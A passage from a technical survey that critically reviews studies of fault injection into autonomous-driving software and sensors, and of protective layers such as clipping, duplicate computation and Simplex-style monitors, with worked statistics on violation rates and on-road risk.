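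STAFI also chooses when the fault begins. It triggers an acceleration fault when the car is closing in on the one ahead and the time gap is too short, and a steering fault to one side when the car is close to that edge of its lane. The comparison faults began at a random moment between 20 and 40 seconds into a 60-second run.

Each method had 400 runs, 20 for each combination of scenario and fault type. Every run began 50 metres behind another car. The four scenarios were a curved road, a lead car slowing to 20 mph at an intersection, a full stop behind an obstacle, and a cut-in. The five fault types were acceleration, steering left, steering right, acceleration while steering left, and acceleration while steering right.

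| Moment of the fault | Choice of bits | Following-distance hazard | Lane-departure hazard | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Top 20 weights | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | STAFI | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Dangerous | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Dangerous | Top 20 weights | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
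| Dangerous | STAFI | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing the bits raised the lane-departure rate from 1% to 68%, but also choosing the moment raised it only to 76%. The moment would probably have mattered more if the random moments had come from the whole run. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues drew them from the 20-to-40-second window, which they picked for its high speed and short distance to the car ahead.

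Faults in the top 50 weights had no measurable effect in the 2026 study, but they led to hazards in 22.7% of OpenPilot runs in the 2024 study. Schmedding and colleagues flipped any two bits of one weight from the start of the run, whereas the 2026 team flipped only sign bits in its comparison runs. Flipping a sign bit changes a weight far less than flipping the top exponent bit can, so STAFI's advantage looks larger than it would against random flips in all 32 bits.

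The team's headline figure, that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazards as the best alternative, is also hard to interpret. It divides the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates (118.25%) by the same sum for the top 20 weights (4%), which counts the many runs with both hazards twice. One of those four percentage points also occurred without any fault, and subtracting it from both sums would raise the ratio to 39.

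The averages also depend on the mix of fault types. Acceleration faults alone led to a lane departure in 32.5% of runs, while the four types that involve steering averaged 87%. There is no reason to expect real memory errors to occur in the same mix.

It is also unclear whether ordinary error-correcting memory would let these faults through. STAFI may pick its two bits from different weights, and unless those weights share a block of memory, the error-correcting code would correct both as separate single-bit errors.

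Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the test on a newer OpenPilot version, 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. They ran each method 40 times, using two of the scenarios and only acceleration faults. Runs without faults had no hazards. With STAFI's faults, 35% of runs had a following-distance hazard, 50% had a lane departure and 27.5% ended in a forward collision.

The two versions' rates aren't comparable because the older one ran in more scenarios, but the 16-bit format does change the effect of a bit flip. Six of its 16 bits are sign or exponent bits, compared with nine of 32 in the 32-bit format, so a random flip is more likely to hit one of them. It is less likely to produce an extremely large number, because flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a small weight by about 65,000 instead of 2¹²⁸.

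### Faults in cameras and laser scanners

Sensors can fail when, for example, a camera lens cracks or a laser scanner is knocked out of position. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) models 16 camera faults and eight laser-scanner faults in Baidu's Apollo, which combines data from both sensors. The paper's tool, FADE, first runs a scenario without a fault and continues only if the car breaks no rule. It then searches for versions of the fault that make the car collide, obstruct other traffic, speed, run a red light or fail to reach its destination.

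The team counted a fault against a scenario only if more than five of the versions they tried caused a violation, which reduces the effect of chance. They tested each fault in 100 scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times.

Laser-scanner faults caused far more violations than camera faults. Tilting the scanner caused violations in 95 of the 100 scenarios on average, and shifting it in 90.6. The same two faults in the camera caused violations in 0.6. Apollo takes its distances to obstacles from the scanner, so a tilt puts every obstacle in the wrong place. When the camera is misaligned, the scanner can make up for it. The worst camera fault was a broken lens, which caused violations in 34.2 scenarios. Mist and dust on the lens caused almost none.

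A shift in the camera's colour balance caused violations in 9.4 scenarios, all involving traffic lights. Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the intersection when the tint was reddish, and mistook yellow lights for green and drove on when it was yellowish.

Tian and colleagues then recreated some of the violations on a real Apollo car by covering the lens with paper, sticking confetti to it, shining a strong lamp at the sensors, or moving the scanner by hand. Cardboard boxes stood in for people and other vehicles. On average, 60% of the simulated violations from a covered lens also occurred on the real car, as did 82% of those from a tilted scanner and 92% of those from strong light, which blinds both sensors at once. The team tested only faults that had often caused violations in simulation, so we don't know whether the faults that seemed harmless there are also harmless on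 the road.

The counts also don't measure how likely a violation is, because FADE adjusts each fault to make it as harmful as possible. A version that chose the fault's settings at random found clearly fewer violations. A count of 95 means that FADE found a harmful tilt in 95 scenarios, not that a typical tilt causes a violation 95% of the time.

### Faults close to the steering and brakes

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran the driving software on a real embedded computer while CARLA simulated the road. This exposes delays and processor errors that a pure simulation can miss. The software had separate modules for perception, planning and control, and the researchers flipped one, three or five bits in the processor while it ran one of these modules. Faults in the control module reduced the share of completed drives most, followed by faults in planning and then perception.

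A wrong steering command goes straight to the wheels, whereas planning and control smooth out an error in a perceived position, and the next camera frame usually replaces it. Control faults did the most damage in sharp turns and overtaking, where the car has little room to recover.

The scenario mattered as much for lost camera frames. These are the shares of drives that the modular software completed:

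| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

When one frame in ten was lost, nearly half of the overtaking attempts failed but car-following was hardly affected, so a suite made up mostly of car-following would make the fault look minor.

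FaultGene is a language model that writes such tests from a description of the scenario and the fault. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts the preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. Its tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order as the hand-made ones. But at 10% frame loss, its tests gave a 62.3% success rate for overtaking, compared with 54.6% for the hand-made tests, so they are better for finding weak points than for measuring them.

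Hegde and colleagues show how fault-tolerant a steering controller can be. They used their method, TIARA, to test a network that finds lane lines and passes the lane centre to a simple controller. They first flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights in turn and checked the result on three still images per scenario. They then simulated full drives with the 1,000 worst faults in each of nine scenarios, which combined three road situations with daylight, night and rain.

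In these 9,000 drives, the car ended up in the wrong lane twice in daylight, three times at night and nine times in rain. Hegde and colleagues conclude that 0.2% to 0.9% of the faults caused a critical failure and that the controller masked the effects of the rest. Those percentages are correct if each weather condition had 1,000 drives. But if the counts cover all three road situations, each condition had 3,000 drives and the failure share was 0.07% to 0.3%.

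The car usually stayed in its lane, but not always smoothly. When another car cut in at night, 70% of the faults changed the steering angle by more than the team's limit. The tests appear to have run at only 12 km/h, which gives a controller plenty of time to correct itself.

The still images were a poor guide to which layers mattered in full drives. On the images with curves or another car, the worst faults were mostly in the early layers. In the full drives, the most critical faults were in the layers nearest the output, and the controller largely masked the effects of the early ones. Schmedding and colleagues found the reverse in four damaged versions of Learning by Cheating. Faults in layers 10 and 30 crashed the car every time, while one in layer 38, near the output, did so in 84.7% of runs. Four faults are too few to settle which layers matter most, and the two networks do different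 jobs. Learning by Cheating plans the whole path, so a badly corrupted output leaves its controller without a usable path to follow.

### What it takes to turn these results into a rate

All of these percentages answer the question of how likely a violation is once a particular fault has occurred. A rate per hour of driving also requires the frequency of each fault:

$$\text{hazards per hour} = \sum_f \lambda_f \, P(\text{hazard} \mid f)$$

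Here $\lambda_f$ is how often fault $f$ occurs per hour, and $P(\text{hazard} \mid f)$ is the probability that it leads to a hazard, averaged over the situations the car meets while the fault lasts.

If two bits flip somewhere in the weights of Learning by Cheating once per million hours, and every weight is equally likely to be hit, the 5.9% figure for random faults implies one hazard per 17 million hours. Faults in the 50 most important weights are more than twice as dangerous, but they barely affect this rate because only about one random error in 425,000 hits one of those weights. These selected faults are more useful for deciding which weights to protect.

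STAFI's 76% can't go into the formula without a count of the other bit pairs that are as harmful as the ones it chose. Each chosen pair is one of more than $10^{16}$ in the network, so its contribution is negligible. But if one pair in a thousand were similarly harmful, their combined contribution would be large, and the study's random runs, which flipped only sign bits, can't rule this out.

How long a fault lasts also matters. A flipped bit in a weight stays flipped until the software reloads the network, which may be at the end of a long trip. The fault in the left-turn branch would have no effect on a straight road, but it would cause trouble at the next left turn. A 60-second run can therefore greatly understate the probability that a lasting fault eventually causes a hazard. Injecting a lasting fault at a dangerous moment is also less artificial than it seems, because such moments come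 up sooner or later.

Accounting for how often faults occur could also reverse the ranking of modules. A fault in the control module does the most harm, but a conventional controller is a short program with few stored values, while a perception network has millions. If memory errors are evenly distributed, nearly all of them occur in the perception network. To decide which module to protect first, a designer needs to know how often faults occur in each module and how much harm they do.

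Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the frequency directly. Their simulated car had to cross a street with five approaching cars that had the right of way. In 9,661 runs the team corrupted the list of vehicles that reached the car's control software, for example by hiding a car, adding one that didn't exist or delaying the information. Another 8,695 runs had no injected errors. The team set the probability of an error at five levels, and their odds ratios correspond to roughly these collision rates:

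| Set probability of an error | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No injection | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 10% |

Overall, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with injection as without. That figure depends on the five levels the team chose, and adding a level of 90% would have raised it.

In about half of the injected runs, the software decided once, at the start, whether an error would occur. At the 1% setting, about 99 in 100 of these runs had no error but still counted as injected runs. If each setting had the same number of runs, the published odds imply that about 20% of the runs in this group that had an error ended in a collision, compared with 4.8% of all runs in the group.

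The direction of traffic also affected the results. All the other cars came from the left. Rotating the perceived scene 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by about seven, while the same rotation to the left made no significant difference. The pattern would probably reverse at a junction with traffic from the right.

One result casts some doubt on the comparison with the fault-free runs. The average smallest distance to another car was 8.62 metres without injection and 1.62 metres shorter at the 1% setting, almost the same reduction as at 50%. Such rare errors can't have had that effect, so switching on the injection software probably changed the runs itself, for instance by altering their timing. Running the baseline with that software on and the error probability set to zero would show whether it did.

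## 2025 to 2026: nominal, faulty and fault-tolerant controllers compared

Fault injection measures how much harm a fault does to an unprotected network. Judging a protective measure takes four sets of runs on the same scenarios and random seeds: the network with and without the protection, each with and without the fault. The fault-free runs matter as much as the faulty ones, because a car drives without a fault nearly all the time. Few studies publish violation rates for all four sets.

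### The four rates in a merging test

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) came close to this comparison in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*. They simulated four cars merging at a motorway slip road, all driven by copies of the same network. In the runs with a fault, one car received a wrong position and speed for one of its neighbours.

The protection is a small extra network with a memory of earlier time steps. From how a neighbour has been moving, it estimates the probability that the latest report is wrong and what the true values are. The driving network receives these estimates along with the report. During training, a third network learned to choose the errors that would disrupt the traffic most. These are the shares of test runs with a collision:

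| | No fault | Random errors | Errors aimed at that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 13.1% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| With protection | 2.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% |

The protected network had far fewer collisions even without faults, so the nearly halved collision rate in the middle column overstates how much the protection helps against faults. Random errors added 8 percentage points to the protected network's collision rate and 6.5 to the unprotected network's. The protection made the cars better at merging in general but did not reduce the extra harm from random errors. It helped only slightly against errors aimed at each network, which added 7.7 points with protection and 8.5 without.

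The memory probably explains the better merging, because the four cars differed in how hard they could accelerate, which a single snapshot of positions and speeds can't show. The error detector caught 9,296 of 9,708 wrong reports and raised only 37 false alarms in nearly 60,000 correct ones. Its corrections reduced the average position error from 9.1 metres to 3.4, which is still most of a car's length.

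The table's results are hard to generalise for two reasons. First, the team trained six copies of each network and tested the best one. Under the kind of errors used in training, the best protected copy crashed in 6.8% of runs, compared with an average of 12.5% across all six. Second, the team trained the unprotected network with errors present, so it isn't a true nominal controller. Networks trained and tested without errors crashed in 11.3% of runs on average, compared with 13.1% for the best unprotected copy in the table.

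### Comparing run by run

With the same scenarios in every set of runs, a tester can compare outcomes scenario by scenario instead of only comparing totals. This is a paired analysis. In an invented test with 200 scenarios, the unprotected network breaks the rule in 30 and the protected one in 18:

| | Protected network keeps the rule | Protected network breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected network keeps the rule | 168 | 2 |
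| Unprotected network breaks it | 14 | 16 |

The two networks ran on the same scenarios. The paired table shows that the outcome changed in only 16 of them, and 14 of those changes were improvements. If the protection made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 2 would happen about 0.4% of the time. If the networks had run on separate sets of scenarios, the difference of 30 against 18 would be unconvincing, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about 6% of the time.

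The table also shows the two scenarios in which the protection caused a violation, so a tester can replay them to find out why. Comparing only the totals would miss them because the 14 improvements outnumber them.

Small tests give weak evidence even with pairing. By the zero-failure formula, a protected controller that completes 20 runs without a violation may still have a true violation rate of up to about 14% (one-sided 95% limit). Suppose the unprotected controller broke the rule in three of the same 20 scenarios. All three changes favour the protection, but if it had no effect, three changes would still all go the same way a quarter of the time. Getting below the usual 5% threshold takes at least six changes, all in the same direction.

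A shared random seed guarantees only that the two runs of a pair start alike. Once the protected car brakes earlier, the traffic around it develops differently. The protection software, like the injection software, should run in all four sets, with its output disconnected where it doesn't apply, so that a change in timing isn't mistaken for an effect of the protection.

### Correction: clipping values inside the network

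Ranger clips the network's internal values to the range seen in fault-free drives, so it corrects a fault's effects without needing to detect the fault. Schmedding and colleagues inserted clipping steps after important layers of Learning by Cheating and set the limits once, before any tests, from drives in cloudy weather.

Ranger made the network more resilient to two-bit faults in its 500 most important weights. Resilience improved on a curved road, a straight road and a turn at an intersection, in cloudy, rainy and wet conditions and at sunset. The improvement was marked in cloudy weather, for which the limits had been set.

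How much it helps depends heavily on where the fault is, as the team's four damaged copies of the network show:

| Layer with the fault | Accidents without Ranger | Accidents with Ranger | Lane crossings without Ranger | Lane crossings with Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 91% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% | 53.3% | 32.7% |

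Suppose an internal value normally lies between 0 and 8 and should be 1 at a given moment, but a flipped bit makes it enormous. Ranger reduces it to 8, which is still wrong. In layer 10, that 8 is one input among many, and later layers can compensate for the error. In the last layers, it affects the planned path almost directly, so the car follows a plausible but wrong path.

With the fault in layer 38, Ranger cut lane crossings by more than a third but accidents by only 6.3 points, so a tester who counted only lane crossings would overrate Ranger.

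Clipping also can't stop a fault that keeps every value within the clipping limits. For example, flipping a weight's sign bit leaves its magnitude unchanged, and the searches for critical faults described earlier often chose sign bits.

The comparison covered only damaged networks, so it did not measure one of the four rates, how often the car breaks a rule with Ranger and no fault. That rate could matter at sunset, when strong light may push correct values beyond the limits recorded in cloudy weather.

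### Detection: two copies with alternating data

Another approach is to run the software twice and compare the results. Full duplication needs twice the processors and memory. *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiverseAV, a design that needs less hardware. It runs two copies of the driving software on one processor and sends them alternate sensor readings, so one copy gets the first camera frame, the other gets the second, and so on.

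Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so the two copies should give similar steering, throttle and brake commands. But the frames differ a lot at the bit level. If a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in each of its three colours, 18 of its 24 bits change. A brief processor fault affects only one copy, so its commands drift from the other's. A permanent fault affects both, but usually corrupts them differently because they are processing different bits. When the commands differ too much, DiverseAV raises an alarm and a backup system is supposed to bring the car to a safe state.

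DiverseAV was tested by injecting faults into processor instructions while Learning by Cheating drove in simulation, both on long everyday routes and in short, risky situations. For faults in the graphics processor, 87% of DiverseAV's alarms were justified, and it caught 87% of the dangerous faults. A simpler detector that watches a single copy of the controller for sudden jumps in its commands had 17% of its alarms justified and caught 52% of the dangerous faults. Every fault in the main processor either had no effect or made the software crash or hang, which other checks detect.

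DiverseAV missed about one in eight dangerous faults, but the team estimates only about a 0.001 probability that a missed fault leads to a hazard. These figures are consistent if only about 1% of the injected faults were dangerous.

Each unjustified alarm would also stop a car that could have driven on safely. These alarms occurred only in runs with a fault. DiverseAV's lack of alarms in fault-free runs is the most important result for everyday use, although the strength of this evidence depends on how many fault-free runs there were. Each copy also gets only half the sensor data. The team found no loss of safety from this in its scenarios, and cites earlier work in which a car could often manage with a third of the usual camera frames.

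These tests cover faults in calculations. The team assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so the results don't apply directly to corrupted weights of the kind tested with Ranger. They also assumed a working backup system, so they measured how often DiverseAV detects danger, not how often the car avoids it.

### Override: a safety layer with the last word

Many safety layers follow the Simplex architecture from control engineering. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller drives most of the time, with no guarantee of safety. A simple safe controller can, for example, bring the system to a halt. A monitor decides which controller is in charge. The KeYmaera X monitor for the motorway network worked this way, with full braking as the safe action.

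The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. It also needs a rule for switching back, because rapid alternation between two controllers can make a car unstable even when each would be stable alone. A timer can also trigger the switch, so that the system is protected against late outputs as well as wrong ones.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested two safety layers around TransFuser++, the driving network from the Fail2Drive comparison. Both use a laser scanner and a simple geometric method that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. From this the team derives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The older layer makes an emergency stop for any nearby obstacle that the network has missed. The newer one also uses the network's estimate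 of the lane lines to brake for obstacles in the car's lane, only release the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignore the rest.

To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present. Each version had ten runs per situation:

| | Obstacle in the lane: collisions | Obstacle in the lane: trips completed | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: trips completed |
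|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Older safety layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Newer safety layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

With the obstacle in the lane, both layers prevented every collision. But ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26%, and these runs were nearly identical, so the proof about braking distance is stronger evidence than the collision count.

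Neither layer completed a trip there, because the test ended as soon as the car had stopped. The result doesn't show whether the car could have waited for a gap and gone round a parked car, as a driver would, or would have blocked the lane indefinitely. The team partly answered this in nuPlan, another simulator, with a planner that can take account of the obstacles the safety layer reports. The planner changed lanes in time and completed 29 of 39 trips.

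With a harmless obstacle in the next lane, the network alone finished every trip, averaging about 10.5 seconds. The older layer made a needless emergency stop in nine of ten runs. The newer layer completed seven trips in about 15 seconds each.

This gain depends on correct lane lines. When only the obstacle detection fails, the newer layer is as safe as the older one. When the lane detection fails too, it is less safe. Write $a$ for the probability that wrong lane lines alone cause a failure, $b$ for the probability that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and $c$ for the probability that wrong lane lines mislead the safety layer. If both detections are wrong, the failure probabilities are

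$$\text{older layer: } a \qquad \text{newer layer: } a + bc - abc \qquad \text{no layer: } a + b - ab$$

With invented values of 0.3 for $a$, 0.9 for $b$ and 0.5 for $c$, these come to 30%, about 62% and 93%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but that is true only if $c$ is small or the two detections rarely fail together. Both outputs come from one network, so a corrupted weight in a shared layer could damage both. The experiment didn't test this, because it changed the commands and left the lane detection intact.

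### Commands that are safe to drive but wrong for the trip

A safety layer that checks only for collisions will accept a command that takes the car smoothly into a restricted zone. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected such errors into the motorway simulator highway-env, where the car has to pass required checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and finish within a budget. These faults change the high-level commands so that the car skips a checkpoint, heads for a restricted zone or wastes too much of its budget.

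Their monitor predicts the next few steps under each command. If any predicted state is unsafe or would make the mission impossible, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows down instead. They tested the monitor with a rule-based planner and, in a smaller pilot, with a ready-made neural network that chooses lane changes and speeds. These are the shares of missions that succeeded under faults:

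| Source of commands | Runs per method | No protection | Layer that checks driving safety only | Layer that also checks the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | 108 | 44% | 44% | 73% |
| Neural network | 36 | 28% | 25% | 75% |

The neural network's mission success rate rose from 28% to 75%, or from 10 successful missions to 27, which is far too large a difference to be chance. But a failed mission isn't necessarily a safety violation, since the car may only have missed a checkpoint. Entering a restricted zone is closer to one. For the rule-based planner, the monitor cut restricted-zone entries from 31% of runs to 15%. The neural network entered a restricted zone in 17% of runs (six) with the mission check and 22% (eight) with the driving-safety layer, a difference that could easily be chance.

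The fallback controller seems to be the weak point. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed missions in which the monitor had stepped in but the fallback couldn't prevent the failure. In 24 of them, the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Dense traffic was a factor in 21 of the 30.

The fault-free test provides much less evidence. Depending on how far ahead the monitor looked, it rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, and 67% to 100% of missions succeeded. All the success rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per setting. There is no matching success rate for the unprotected planner, so the results don't show how many missions failed because of the monitor.

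### Safety layers against ordinary driving errors

Other safety layers target mistakes that a network makes without any fault. Tests of these layers inject no faults, so they compare only two of the four rates, those of the nominal controller with and without protection. The results give little evidence of how the layers would perform under faults. For example, if a layer relies on the network's perception of the road, a single corrupted weight may cause errors in both the layer and the steering.

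Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a layer that predicts three seconds ahead where the car and everyone around it will be. It takes over when most of its recent checks find a coming collision or a missed stop signal, or when the car has been stuck for some time. A conventional car-following program then drives, going round obstacles if necessary, and returns control after 20 clean checks in a row. The team ran three end-to-end networks on the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive and on 20 long CARLA routes, and repeated everything five times. These are the results for Bench2Drive:

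| Network | Collisions per km, alone | With Argus | With Argus and exact positions | Successful routes, alone | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 | 14.5% | 32.7% |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 14.1% | 39.5% |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 | 17.3% | 39.1% |

Argus halved the collision rate and more than doubled the number of successful routes. On the long routes, it reduced collisions by about two thirds on average, but no network finished any of those routes, with or without Argus.

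Argus still had about four collisions per kilometre on Bench2Drive even when the simulator gave it the exact position of every road user. Wang and colleagues give a proof that the car stays safe if its perception and its predictions of movement are accurate. Perception was perfect in these runs, so inaccurate predictions probably caused the collisions. The predictions are based on each vehicle keeping its current steering and acceleration for three seconds, which is wrong when a driver cuts in and then brakes.

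The team counted a takeover as necessary if a violation would otherwise have followed within three seconds, and by that standard more than a third of the takeovers were unnecessary. Necessity is hard to judge, because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would have proved it necessary. Argus missed about 6% of the dangerous moments. The team accepted many false alarms to keep misses low, which makes sense when a miss can cause a crash.

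Delay could be a bigger problem on a real road. Argus's setting requires four alarms among the last five checks, which takes about 0.2 seconds of simulated time. But each check took 0.37 seconds to compute on the team's hardware, mostly to build a map of the surroundings from the camera images. The simulator pauses during this computation. On a real road, four checks at that rate would take about 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres.

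Wang and colleagues are the only team here to report paired statistics. They used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between matched results is larger than the scatter in those differences would explain. The improvement was clear across towns ($p = 4 \times 10^{-10}$) and across weather conditions ($p = 0.0003$). They also report an average p-value of 0.026 over several measures, which is less useful because individual p-values can be well above 0.05 even when their average is below it.

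### A guard that can only slow the car down

The guard tested on Fail2Drive, the benchmark that pairs familiar hazards with altered versions, is simpler. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues placed it between the already trained network TFv6 and the car's controls. Each of its five rules limits either the throttle and brake or the steering. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and sharp steering at speed. If a command is outside the limits, the guard replaces it with the nearest one inside them.

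The guard checks for obstacles only along the network's planned path, so a car parked at the kerb doesn't trigger it. It brakes for any solid object on the radar, even one the network can't identify. This stopped the car in front of a wall painted to look like open road, a kind of obstacle that the best networks had failed to handle.

| | Altered routes, alone | Altered routes, with guard | Ordinary routes, alone | Ordinary routes, with guard |
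|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful routes | 70.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, those with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and those with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by five to eight points. When the network planned a path into oncoming traffic, the guard stopped the car, which stayed there until time ran out. The driving score barely improved because it penalises lost time as well as collisions. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reasonably blame the score for this, but a car stuck in its lane is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

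The figures for the network alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself. The comparison therefore isn't paired, and differences in hardware or software could account for some of the gap. The fall in pedestrian and fixed-object collisions seems too large for these differences to explain fully, but they could easily explain the one-point loss of success on ordinary routes.

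On Bench2Drive, where TFv6 rarely fails, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, equivalent to about nine more failed routes out of 220.

### How common a fault must be for protection to pay

All these measures help in some situations and cost something in others, so the balance depends on how often each situation occurs. In an invented example, protection cuts the violation rate under a certain fault from 60% to 10%. Without the fault, it raises the rate from 0.50% to 0.51%, for instance because the car sometimes brakes needlessly and drifts over a line. If a fraction $q$ of all scenarios has the fault, the protection prevents more violations than it causes when

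$$q \times 50 > (1-q) \times 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

The protection pays only if the fault is present in more than about 1 in 5,000 scenarios:

| Scenarios with the fault | Violations per million scenarios, unprotected | Violations per million scenarios, protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,950 | 6,049 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,595 | 5,195 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5,119 | 5,119 |
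| 1 in 100,000 | 5,006 | 5,101 |

Testing only the faulty controllers would show a sixfold improvement in every row, including the last, where the protection makes the car perform slightly worse.

Whether 1 in 5,000 is a high rate depends on the fault. Jha and colleagues cite the international standard for vehicle electronics, which at its highest safety level allows the main chip fewer than 10 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. If each scenario lasts a minute, that limit is one failure in six billion scenarios, so protection against these failures alone would have to leave fault-free driving almost unchanged. Dirty lenses and knocked laser scanners are far more common. They also persist, so an hour of driving with a dirty lens counts as 60 faulty scenarios.

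The same calculation works for the guard on Fail2Drive, with altered routes in place of faults. The guard gains 10.6 points of success on altered routes and loses one point on ordinary ones, so it raises the overall success rate if more than about one route in 12 is altered. With the larger loss measured on Bench2Drive, more than one route in four would have to be altered. A tester who cares mainly about collisions would use collision rates instead, which would probably favour the guard more, because much of what it loses is time.

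The calculation also treats all violations as equally serious. If the protection prevents crashes but adds brief lane crossings, it is worth having even when faults are much rarer than the calculated threshold. A fair comparison uses the same rule, such as "no collision", for all four rates.

The protected controller's violation rate without a fault is the hardest of the four rates to measure well, because protection changes it so little. If the two controllers ran on separate sets of scenarios, each would need about 3.9 million runs to give an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 0.51% and 0.50%. If both ran on the same scenarios and protection only ever added violations, about 60,000 scenarios would be enough, because six outcomes would be expected to change, all in the same direction.

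## 2025 to 2026: from a suite's violation rate to risk on the road

The danger from any weakness in a controller depends on how often the car meets the scenario that exposes it. A suite's violation rate doesn't reflect how often each scenario occurs on the road, because the suite's designers chose how many scenarios of each kind to include. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues described what a tester needs to estimate the risk on the road from such a rate, borrowing much of the method from research on ordinary software.

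### The probability of failure per scenario

Their central quantity is the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational distribution, which describes how often each scenario occurs where the car is meant to drive. A failure can be any event the tester cares about, such as a collision or a near miss. This probability is the weighted average $\mu$ that importance sampling estimates, where $p(x)$ is again the frequency of scenario $x$ and $P(A \mid x)$ is the chance of a violation in it.

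Suites usually consist of logical scenarios, such as cut-ins or pedestrian crossings, so it helps to group the sum the same way. Write $D_i$ for the set of concrete scenarios in logical scenario $i$, and $w_i$ for the share of all scenarios on the road that belong to it. Multiplying and dividing each group by $w_i$ gives

$$\mu = \sum_i \sum_{x \in D_i} P(A \mid x)\,p(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_{x \in D_i} P(A \mid x)\,\frac{p(x)}{w_i}$$

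Here $\mu_i$ is the violation rate within logical scenario $i$. The risk is the sum over logical scenarios of each scenario's violation rate times its frequency.

The sum is correct only if the logical scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything the car meets. A cut-in at a junction in the rain could belong to three of them. A scenario nobody thought of has no term in the sum, which amounts to assuming it never causes a violation.

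The violation rate within each logical scenario also needs weighting. In the importance-sampling example, the unweighted share of cut-ins with a violation was about 700 times too high.

A rate per scenario depends on how long a scenario lasts. Cutting the same drives into scenarios half as long roughly halves the rate without making the car safer. Counting encounters per hour avoids this problem, and *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* defines exposure as the expected number of times a car meets a given kind of scenario in an hour of driving. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, put the accident rate of average German drivers at about $10^{-5}$ per hour. A car that meets 30 scenarios an hour would match that rate with one accident in three million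 scenarios. By the zero-failure bound, showing this would take about nine million runs without an accident.

### Two controllers that change places

In an invented suite, controllers A and B each drive many runs of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Share on the road | A breaks the rule | B breaks the rule | Contribution to A's risk | Contribution to B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady following | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.90% | 1.80% |
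| Gentle cut-in | 8% | 4% | 6% | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| Abrupt cut-in | 2% | 20% | 8% | 0.40% | 0.16% |
| Unweighted average | | 8.3% | 5.3% | | |
| Weighted by frequency | | | | 1.62% | 2.44% |

B has a lower violation rate than A in the suite, but A has a lower risk on the road, because abrupt cut-ins make up a third of the suite and only a fiftieth of the driving. More than half of A's risk comes from steady following, even though A almost never fails there. Halving A's failures in steady following would lower its risk by 0.45 points, compared with 0.20 for halving its failures in abrupt cut-ins.

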